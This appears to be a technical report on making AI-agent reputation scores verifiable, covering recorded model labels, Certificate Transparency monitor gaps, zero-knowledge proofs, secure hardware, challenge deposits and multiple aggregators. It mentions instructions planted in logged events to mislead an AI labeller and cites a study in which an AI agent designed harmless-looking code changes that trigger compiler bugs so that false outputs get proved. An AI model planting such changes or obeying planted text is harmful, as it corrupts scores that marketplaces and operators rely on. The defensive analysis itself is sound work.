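A scoring program that uses an AI model to decide which events are violations breaks the rules for repeatable code, because the model's output can vary. ActiveGraph therefore records the output. When someone repeats the calculation, the software looks up the recorded output by a hash of the whole request instead of calling the model again.

If an aggregator records the labels its model produced, a checker who uses them will get exactly the published score. This confirms only the arithmetic, so an aggregator that labelled three violations "failure" and falsely claimed that the model had produced those labels would still pass the check every time.

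Asking the model again is more informative, but the checker then has to decide what a disagreement means. Repeating the requests also costs far more than the rest of the job. In one ActiveGraph log, the software estimated that a short request cost a tenth of a cent. At that price, labelling ten million events would cost $10,000, while storing them for a month costs 59 cents. Long contracts and emails would cost more to label.

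When Sediqin and colleagues check benchmark results, they use the model only to label pieces of evidence. They accept a label only if at least two of three votes agree on it, and fixed rules turn the labels into a verdict. If the model mislabels 1% of events and its mistakes are independent, the majority label would be wrong about 0.03% of the time. For the 990 events in the worked example that aren't violations, the expected number of false violations would fall from about ten to 0.3. The mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, though, and an instruction planted in an event could cause the model to mislabel it all three times. Using three votes would also raise the cost of checking ten million events to $30,000.

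A sensible compromise is to record each request, the model's version and all three votes, then have people label a random sample. This would reveal a model that is often wrong or that consistently favours certain operators, but it would probably miss three false labels in a large log.

### The Combined Evidence Protocol

Kroehl's public test of whether enough independent organisations have adopted a set of admission rules is called the Combined Evidence Protocol, and it relies on recomputation to avoid a trusted measurer. Kroehl considers three other ways to certify the result and rejects them. A named person may leave or lose the key, a single blockchain may halt or split, and a single service may shut down or fall to an attacker. Under the protocol, anyone can run the same short program:

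1. Read a hash from a blockchain, download the data it covers and check that they match.
2. Keep the organisations that are active, have at least the minimum trust score and pass the filter for fake identities.
3. Put organisations whose endorsers largely overlap into the same cluster.
4. Check five conditions: the objection period has ended without a valid objection, there are enough organisations, there are enough clusters, no organisation has more than 10% of the voting weight, and no cluster has more than 33%.

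The answer is yes only if all five conditions hold. The third step measures overlap with the Jaccard measure, which divides the number of endorsers two organisations share by the number that endorse at least one of them, and the threshold is 0.8. If two organisations have ten endorsers each and share nine, the measure is 9/11, or 0.82, and they are put in one cluster. If they share eight, it is 8/12, or 0.67, and they count as separate. Someone who controls many fake organisations could keep their overlap below the threshold so that they count as separate, so the clusters are reliable only if the filter that runs before them is.

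The trust scores in the second step still come from MolTrust's registry, so the oracle problem still applies to them. The live version requires at least 101 qualifying organisations. If exactly 101 qualify, the registry can change everybody's answer to no by lowering one organisation's score to just below the threshold.

MolTrust could narrow the gap by publishing its scoring formula and the interaction records behind each score. It already anchors the records on a blockchain, and its registry has so few agents that recomputing the scores would take almost no time.

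In the first phase, checkers have to sign data-processing agreements before they see the organisations' data, so checking is not yet open to everyone. Kroehl plans to replace this requirement with zero-knowledge proofs later. A trial version with 11 organisations and three clusters can run the calculation from start to finish.

### How well monitors read certificate logs

*Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (2017) observes that website owners who want to watch Certificate Transparency logs themselves have to download everything, and that this burden seems to have pushed them towards monitors, services that read the logs for them. An owner who relies on a monitor is in much the same position as a marketplace that relies on an aggregator.

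Li and colleagues found in 2018 that the 50 relevant certificate logs had grown by an average of 7.8 million records, or 44 GB, a day since June of that year. Keeping up with them took a dedicated connection of 5 megabits per second. Even the smallest set of logs that covered the certificates Chrome accepts grew by 28 GB a day. A technology company could easily handle this volume, but it is unreasonable to expect that of somebody who runs one website.

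They then asked five monitors for all the valid certificates of 1,000 popular websites. Nobody has a complete list, so they combined the five sets of results into one set of 382,051 certificates and measured each monitor against it.

| Monitor | Certificates missing | Websites with incomplete results |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | 12.6% | 120 |
| crt.sh | 14.4% | 104 |
| Facebook | 34.0% | 289 |
| SSLMate | 47.1% | 164 |
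| Google | 52.3% | 546 |

An honest aggregator with gaps like these could easily get a score wrong. If it lost 14.4% of events at random, it would miss at least three of the ten violations in the worked example about one time in six.

The figures are disputed. Kimura (2023), in *Reliability of Monitors*, asked whether anyone had fixed the problem, and SSLMate's founder, Andrew Ayer, replied that there was no credible evidence of a serious one. According to Ayer, the researchers read only the first page of long lists of results, counted certificates that no browser would accept, and incorrectly matched certificates with their preliminary versions. He says they could not name one valid certificate that his service had really missed, and that they used some of his corrections in the published paper but left other errors in.

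Ayer is defending his own product, but the published figures partly support him. SSLMate was missing almost half of all certificates, yet its results were incomplete for only 164 websites, so the gaps must be concentrated in websites with very many certificates. One would expect this if the researchers had cut long lists short or hit limits on large searches. In a smaller test with 102 certificates the researchers had obtained themselves, SSLMate, Censys, crt.sh and Google returned every certificate within eight hours, while Facebook's monitor was still missing 21 weeks later. This test is more convincing because the researchers knew which certificates should appear, and it suggests that most monitors were better than the table implies.

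#### Changes since 2019

*Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposes "watchers" that send the same searches to several monitors and compare the results. In a 52-day trial, the researchers' software found 14 potential faults in six monitors. One monitor, Entrust Search, treated capital and small letters as different, so an attacker could have hidden a false certificate by writing the website's name in mixed case. The trial took place in early 2020, so it is weak evidence of how the monitors perform today. A watcher also can't detect a certificate that every monitor misses.

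Sun and colleagues cite an increase from about 6 million new records a day in 2018 to 15 million in 2022. They also list Google's search service, which had the largest gaps in the 2019 study, as suspended.

Reading the logs has become easier. Let's Encrypt's *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (2025) describes a new format that stores a log as plain files, which are cheaper to serve and simpler to download. It also says that browsers now accept such logs. Valsorda, whose company runs one for free, says it costs $10,000 a year, including bandwidth. He said in 2026 that his original estimates had been far too cautious. An industry group could afford a public log of agent events at that price. But readers also have to adopt the new format, and MerkleMap, which runs a monitor, has refused to support it because it considers the format a step backwards.

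Owners can still overlook records that concern them. From February 2024 to August 2025, the certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for Cloudflare's internet address 1.1.1.1 without permission. Cloudflare learned of them from outside reports about a year and a half after the first was issued, according to its *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), and found no evidence that anyone had misused them. If a large internet company can overlook certificates for its own address for that long, a small shop probably won't check regularly whether an aggregator counted its reports.

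*SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency logs, notes that monitors can't guarantee complete results, so a fraudulent certificate can be in a log unnoticed. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) analyses a possible remedy, in which receipts let others blame a monitor that failed to raise an alarm when it should have. Owners could then test a monitor at random, and monitors could test one another. Similarly, an aggregator could give each shop a signed receipt for the label it gave the shop's report. If the aggregator later published a different label in its tree, the shop could prove the contradiction with the aggregator's two signatures.

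## Proofs, secure hardware, challenges and multiple aggregators

A marketplace that cannot recompute a score before every purchase needs another reason to trust it. The aggregator can supply a mathematical proof of the calculation, or run it on hardware that reports which program ran. It can also put down a deposit that it loses if somebody disproves the score. The marketplace can also get scores from several aggregators and compare them.

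None of these methods restores events that never reached the log. They differ in which of the aggregator's own falsifications they stop:

| What the aggregator does | Proof | Secure hardware | Challenge | Several aggregators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omits or relabels violations | Yes, if fixed rules set the labels | The same, until someone breaks the hardware | If someone recomputes in time | If most are honest |
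| Uses the wrong penalty or invents a number | Yes | Until someone breaks the hardware | If someone recomputes in time | If most are honest |
| Uses an old checkpoint | Only if the reader demands a recent one | Only if the reader demands a recent one | Only if the rules set a maximum age | If most are honest |
| Signs different scores for different readers | Yes, for any one checkpoint and formula | Until someone breaks the hardware | If a checker sees the false one | If most are honest |
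| Lets planted text mislead its AI model | No | No | Only if the referee can overrule the model | Only if most of their models resist the text |

### Proving the calculation

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a reader that a program produced a certain output without revealing the program's private inputs. For the worked example, it would take four steps:

1. The aggregator publishes the scoring program and an identifier computed from its compiled code.
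2. It runs the program on the log. The program rebuilds the Merkle tree, compares the root with the checkpoint, verifies the events' signatures, counts the outcomes and applies the formula.
3. Proving software records every instruction the program executed and turns that record into a short proof.
4. The marketplace checks the proof against the program's identifier, the checkpoint and the score of 74.

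An aggregator that dropped three violations would get a different root, so it could not prove a score of 80.3 for this checkpoint. Someone who stole the aggregator's signing key could not prove that score either.

The scoring weights can stay private too, if the program checks them against a published hash. The hash must include a random number so that nobody can work out the weights by guessing. A provider could then prove, without an auditor, that it used the same weights for every agent, though the marketplace still wouldn't know whether those weights were sensible.

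### What a proof of the score would cost

General-purpose provers, called zero-knowledge virtual machines (zkVMs), can prove that ordinary programs ran correctly. Their developers mostly measure them on blocks of Ethereum transactions. Kadianakis (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, reported that the time to prove a block had fallen from 16 minutes to 16 seconds in nine months, and the cost 45-fold.

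Proving also needs less hardware than it once did. Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube* describes an early system that needed about 160 graphics processors, costing $300,000 to $400,000, to keep up with most Ethereum blocks. In July, *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs* (Sun, 2026) reported an average of 5.0 seconds per block on four graphics processors, using a preview version of software not meant for production. Sun's company develops that software, and Succinct's figures also describe its own product.

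The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM ‘SP1 Hypercube,’ claims real-time Ethereum proving* describes a demonstration on a block with 143 transactions and gives the work per block as over 600 million cycles, or processor steps. That is about four million cycles per transaction. A logged event should need less, because it requires one signature check, a few hashes and an addition to a counter. Even at four million cycles per event, the 1,000 events in the worked example would take roughly as much work as seven blocks.

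At Sun's speed, the proof would take about 35 seconds. *Faster Real-Time Proving with OpenVM 2.0 Beta* (Sun, 2026) gives an average cost of one cent per block for a cluster of 16 processors, and at that rate the proof would cost about seven cents. Proving a log of ten million events would take four days on four processors and cost about $700.

A less optimized system could be far slower. In the *Execution Proof Performance Report*, 16 signature checks added 27 seconds to a proof, or 1.7 seconds each. At that rate, the signature checks alone would take 28 minutes for 1,000 events and more than six months for ten million. Advertised speeds can also cover only part of the proving process. ZKsync advertises 21.8 million cycles per second for the first stage of its prover, but 8.5 million for the whole process.

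Each new proof can include a check of the previous one, so the aggregator's program has to read only the events added since then. If the log grew by 10,000 events, the update would take about six minutes and cost 70 cents on the same assumptions. A newcomer with no saved totals could also check the totals using a proof of less than 300 kB instead of downloading 5.1 GB.

### Proving what an AI model answered

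The proof takes much more computation if an AI model labels the events, because it has to cover the model's calculations too. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects figures for several systems, and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) adds zkPyTorch. *ZKTorch* (2025) describes a system that proves the calculations of GPT-2, a small early language model, six times faster than an older system.

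| System | Model | Reported proving time |
|---|---|---|
| ZKTorch | GPT-2 | 599 seconds |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | 0.30 seconds per generated token |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 86 tokens per minute |
| zkPyTorch | Llama-3, 8 billion parameters | 150 seconds per token |
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens per second |

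The systems ran on different hardware and at different security levels, so readers can't use the table to rank them. Attestable's figure is about 20 times faster per token than zkLLM's, for a model more than twice the size, but Xia and colleagues note that it comes from a vendor's blog post without peer review.

Suppose each event in the worked example contains 2,048 tokens, about the length of a long email. At zkLLM's speed, proving the labels for all 1,000 events would take more than nine days. If fixed rules could classify 99% of the events, proving the other ten would take just over two hours. *Beyond Training* (2026), an assessment of technical options for AI governance, rates such proofs as still needing research and development. None of the four vendors it examined offers them.

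Such a proof shows that a particular model gave a particular label, so an aggregator can't attribute labels its staff invented to the model. The proof doesn't show that the label was right. The provers that Xia and colleagues measured also convert a model's numbers to a less precise format, so the converted model may label a borderline event differently from the original.

### Faults in the compiler and the proof system

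A proof covers the compiled program, while people who review the formula read its source code. Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026), in *Proving the Wrong Program*, tested what happens when a faulty compiler mistranslates the source code. They collected 88 known compiler bugs and wrote or obtained a small program that triggers each one. On the zkVM SP1, 48 of these programs gave a wrong output, which SP1 would have proved just as it would a correct one.

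Existing software rarely runs into such bugs by accident. The researchers built 13 real programs with both faulty and corrected compilers and got the same results on every input they tried. But when they asked an AI agent to design harmless-looking changes that would trigger a known bug, it succeeded in 11 of 20 projects, at about $40 per project. The altered program gave a wrong output in four cases and failed on valid input in eight others.

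An insider at an aggregator could use the same method. The source code would still produce a score of 74, but the compiled program would produce 80, and the proof would verify. Someone who recomputed the score with a different compiler would probably notice the difference. An aggregator can reduce the risk by keeping its compiler up to date, though an attacker may know of a bug that nobody has reported.

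The proof system can also fail. Tan and colleagues cite a forged withdrawal in September 2026 that cost the payment protocol Payy about $1.9 million. Payy had specified its calculation correctly, but the proof software it relied on contained a bug.

Mathematical weaknesses should worry a buyer of scores less than bugs. Many provers rely on unproven conjectures, and researchers have recently disproved some of them. Kadianakis warns that a system advertised as having 100 bits of security might have only 80, so an attacker would need about a millionth as many attempts. The Ethereum Foundation aims to reach 128 bits without such conjectures by the end of 2026. Even at 80 bits, forging one trust score would be extremely expensive.

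### Earlier reputation schemes

Researchers used such proofs for reputation well before AI agents. *A Decentralized Privacy Preserving Reputation Protocol for the Malicious Adversarial Model* (Hasan, Brunie and colleagues, 2013) describes a protocol designed to let people submit honest ratings without fear of retaliation. Participants encrypt their ratings with a scheme in which multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encryption of the sum of the original numbers, so others can add the ratings without reading them. A proof attached to each rating shows that it is within the permitted range, which would have ruled out a rating of −155,000 on ERC-8004. The protocol can compute only sums and averages, but the worked formula needs little more than that.

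Dimitriou's *Decentralized reputation* removes the aggregator. Each participant keeps a reputation token on an append-only ledger and proves its own score, or only that the score reaches some minimum. An agent with a score of 84 could prove only that it has at least 80. Hiding the exact score makes the agent harder to recognize under another pseudonym. The scheme relies on a registrar to ensure that each participant has only one identity. The paper leaves undeserved negative ratings out of scope because cryptography alone can't distinguish them from deserved ones.

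### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. To use one for scores:

1. The aggregator publishes its program, and reviewers compile it and note the hash.
2. The aggregator loads the program into the protected area, where the processor hashes it.
3. The program creates a signing key that should never leave the protected area.
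4. The processor signs an attestation containing the program's hash and the new public key. A certificate from the manufacturer vouches for the processor.
5. The marketplace checks the attestation and accepts only scores signed with that key.

On secure hardware, the program runs at close to normal speed, so a score over ten million events would take about as long as an ordinary recomputation. Even a large AI model can run this way. Secure hardware is therefore the most practical option when a model labels the events, provided the marketplace trusts the processor's manufacturer and design.

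Attestation shows which code ran, not whether its inputs were complete or recent. The aggregator still controls the network connection and can feed the program an old checkpoint with valid signatures. The program therefore has to rebuild the tree itself and include the checkpoint in the signed score.

Researchers have repeatedly published attacks on this hardware, including some that recover attestation keys from a server the attacker can physically access. Someone with such a key could sign an attestation for a program that never ran, until the manufacturer revoked the key. This is a serious concern here because the aggregator may own the server. Attestation protects well against remote intruders and staff without access to the machine. It protects much better against the aggregator's owners if an unrelated company houses the server.

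Secure hardware can also back up a proof. Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs* mentions an option to add it to Succinct's prover. If a reader requires both safeguards, a bug in the proof system is not enough to forge a score.

### Scores that stand unless someone objects

Kroehl models MolTrust's public test on optimistic rollups, which process blockchain transactions elsewhere and post the results. The results stand unless somebody recomputes them and objects in time. An aggregator could issue scores in the same way:

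1. It publishes the score, the checkpoint, the hash of the scoring program and a deposit.
2. For a fixed period, anyone with the log can recompute the score and challenge it, putting down a smaller deposit.
3. The two sides narrow their disagreement to one step of the calculation.
4. A referee checks that step, and the losing side forfeits its deposit.

Narrowing the dispute keeps the referee's work small. Suppose the aggregator relabelled three violations as failures, so it claims 53 failures and 7 violations in 1,000 events, while the challenger counts 50 and 10. The referee asks both sides for their running totals after event 500. These match, so the errors are in the second half. The totals differ after event 750 but match after event 625, so there is an error between events 626 and 750.

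Each answer halves the remaining range, and after ten questions only event 720 is left. Both sides count 677 completions, 38 failures and 4 violations through event 719, but the aggregator counts event 720 as a failure and the challenger counts it as a violation. The referee reads that one event, checks its inclusion proof and applies the rule.

A dispute over a log of ten million events needs only 24 questions. If each answer is due within an hour, the dispute would last at most a day, and a side that stops answering loses. Xia and colleagues note that this method needs only one of the parties doing the calculation to be honest. The calculation also has to give the same result on different machines, which takes extra work for AI models.

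The main weakness is delay. A marketplace that waits 24 hours for objections can't require a score less than 30 seconds old. If it acts immediately, a successful challenge can bring compensation but may not undo the purchase. Kroehl's 31-day period suits occasional decisions about rules, but a score used for payments would be out of date long before it ended.

The aggregator also has to publish the events so that challengers can recompute the scores. If it lost any dispute in which the data was missing, it couldn't escape challenges by withholding the log.

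### How large the deposit must be

Cheating stops paying when the expected penalty exceeds the gain:

p × L > g

Here p is the chance of detection, L is the penalty and g is the gain. If an operator offers $5,000 for a false score, the penalty must exceed $10,000 when the chance of detection is 50%, and $100,000 when it is 5%. If the only check is a random sample of 299 entries from ten million, and the aggregator has hidden three violations, the penalty must exceed about $55 million.

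A deposit also has to cover all the false scores an aggregator might sell before anyone catches it. Suppose it sells 100 false scores for $5,000 each, and each has an independent 5% chance of detection. Somebody will almost certainly catch at least one, but the aggregator has collected $500,000 by then, so a deposit of $100,000 is far too small.

Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, derives a similar condition for agents that exaggerate their abilities. Exaggeration becomes unprofitable when the cost of keeping it up exceeds the gain. In Mittal's simulation, the average reliability of the market jumped from about 65% to 92% when the cost passed that point. Mittal chose both the gain and the agents' reliability, so the result illustrates the argument but can't be used to set the size of a real deposit.

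#### Paying the checkers

If checkers earn money only when they find a false score, a system that deters cheating also deprives them of income. Once they stop checking, cheating becomes worthwhile again. Suppose one score in 1,000 is false. A checker who spends $1 per check needs a reward of more than $1,000 per discovery to make a profit. If each check requires an AI model to relabel ten million events at a cost of $10,000, the reward has to exceed $10 million.

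A referee could give checkers a reason to keep checking by planting false scores for fictitious agents and paying anyone who finds them. If 1% of scores were planted and each check cost $1, a reward of just over $100 per planted score would cover the cost of checking. Relying parties could instead pay checkers a regular fee, but each would prefer to let the others pay. Aggregators could easily afford the fee, but checkers who depend on them for income may hesitate to challenge them.

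A successful challenger shouldn't receive the whole deposit, because an aggregator that expects to lose could challenge itself from a second account and recover its money. Mittal proposes paying the forfeited deposit to the party harmed by the false evaluation. This avoids much of the problem if the harmed party is genuine, but checkers then need a separate reward.

### Several aggregators

If five aggregators apply the same formula to the same checkpoint, the marketplace can use their median score. Suppose three honest aggregators report 74, one invents a score of 88, and another stops early and reports 92.2. The mean is 80.4, which would admit the agent, while the median is 74. An operator would have to bribe three of the five to control the median.

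The median is less reliable when honest aggregators use different formulas. Suppose three honest scores are 70, 74 and 84, with a median of 74. If two dishonest aggregators report 100, the median of all five rises to 84 and the agent gets in. Different formulas spread the honest scores over a range, and a dishonest minority can move the median within it.

A threshold signature gives the marketplace a single score to check. The five aggregators hold shares of one signing key, and at least three must take part to produce a signature. Each recomputes the score before contributing. Forging a score then takes three dishonest aggregators, but three can also stop all scores by refusing to sign. If the group requires four signers, forgery takes four dishonest aggregators, but two refusals are enough to stop all scores.

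With many threshold schemes, the finished signature doesn't show who took part, so investigators can't tell which members approved a false score. Separate signatures would identify them, and five Ed25519 signatures take up only 320 bytes, so the space saved by a threshold signature is rarely worth the loss of accountability. Either way, each of five aggregators has to do the full calculation, and relying parties will eventually pay for the extra computing.

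#### Aggregators that fail together

Suppose each aggregator has a 5% chance of issuing a false score for an agent, independently of the others. The chance that at least three of five do so is about 0.12%. If there is also a 2% chance of a fault that affects all five, the overall chance rises to about 2.1%, which is 18 times as high.

Like witnesses, five aggregators may share an owner or depend on fees from the same large operator. If they all read one event stream, a gap in it will affect every score. If they use the same AI model, one planted instruction can mislead them all. Mittal similarly argues that agents with shared training data and prompts tend to make the same mistakes, so a large majority can be wrong together.

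Shared code is harder to avoid because members of a threshold group must sign exactly the same score. They could agree on a written formula that uses whole numbers, then each write their own program for it and use a different compiler. That would protect them from a bug in any one program, but not from a mistake in the formula.

A marketplace also has to judge whether aggregators are independent. Kroehl infers independence from who endorses whom, because organisations can describe themselves however they like. The planned live version of MolTrust's test would require four clusters, partly to allow for one that an attacker controls, but Kroehl calls this a rule of thumb. Endorsements won't reveal a common owner or copied code, so a marketplace should ask about both directly.

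### Logging every issued score

Recording every issued score in a public append-only log would let outsiders compare the scores sent to different relying parties. The aggregator would log each signed score and send it with an inclusion proof, and relying parties would reject any score without one. If the aggregator issued two different scores for the same agent, checkpoint and formula, both would be in the log, and anyone who found them could prove the fraud.

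Frequent updates make such a log large. If 170,000 agents received a new score every 30 seconds, the log would gain about 490 million records a day, or 245 GB at 500 bytes each. Hourly scores would take about 2 GB a day. An aggregator could also log a score only when it changes or when someone requests it.

The log can show that an aggregator gave readers different scores, but not that it gave every reader the same false score. It also publishes scores that operators may want to keep private. Encrypting the score but leaving the agent, checkpoint and formula readable would keep the score private and still show when two records cover the same calculation. Investigators could then ask the holders of both records to disclose the scores.

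### Evaluations that others can rerun

Mittal applies similar ideas to test scores. The title of Mittal's paper refers to George Akerlof's market for lemons, in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones and pay only an average price, so sellers of good products leave. Agents have the same problem if anyone can easily claim to be reliable. An independent evaluator can help, but callers must then trust the evaluator.

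Mittal therefore wants evaluators to attest to the tests they ran rather than vouch for the agent. An evaluator would sign a statement that it ran a public benchmark with a particular random seed, and attach the transcript. Others could rerun the test and expose invented results. Evaluators would publish their statements in an append-only log and could put down deposits.

Callers would not depend entirely on these evaluations, because they could set their own test tasks and compare an evaluator's predictions with how agents performed for them. A corrupt evaluator would then waste their time and money, but they could go back to testing agents themselves.

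A marketplace would detect a large exaggeration from its own results much sooner than a small one. In the worked example, hiding three violations lowers the apparent violation rate from 1% to 0.7%. A marketplace would need to observe roughly 5,000 tasks to have a good chance of telling those rates apart, and the agent's entire history contains 1,000.

Mittal acknowledges several other limits. Collusion between an agent's provider and an evaluator can be profitable until callers have gathered enough results of their own. Reruns cost money, and they expose invented results but not a biased choice of tests. Some evaluations can't be repeated at all, because the tests are private or the agent's answers vary too much, so callers have to trust the evaluator again.
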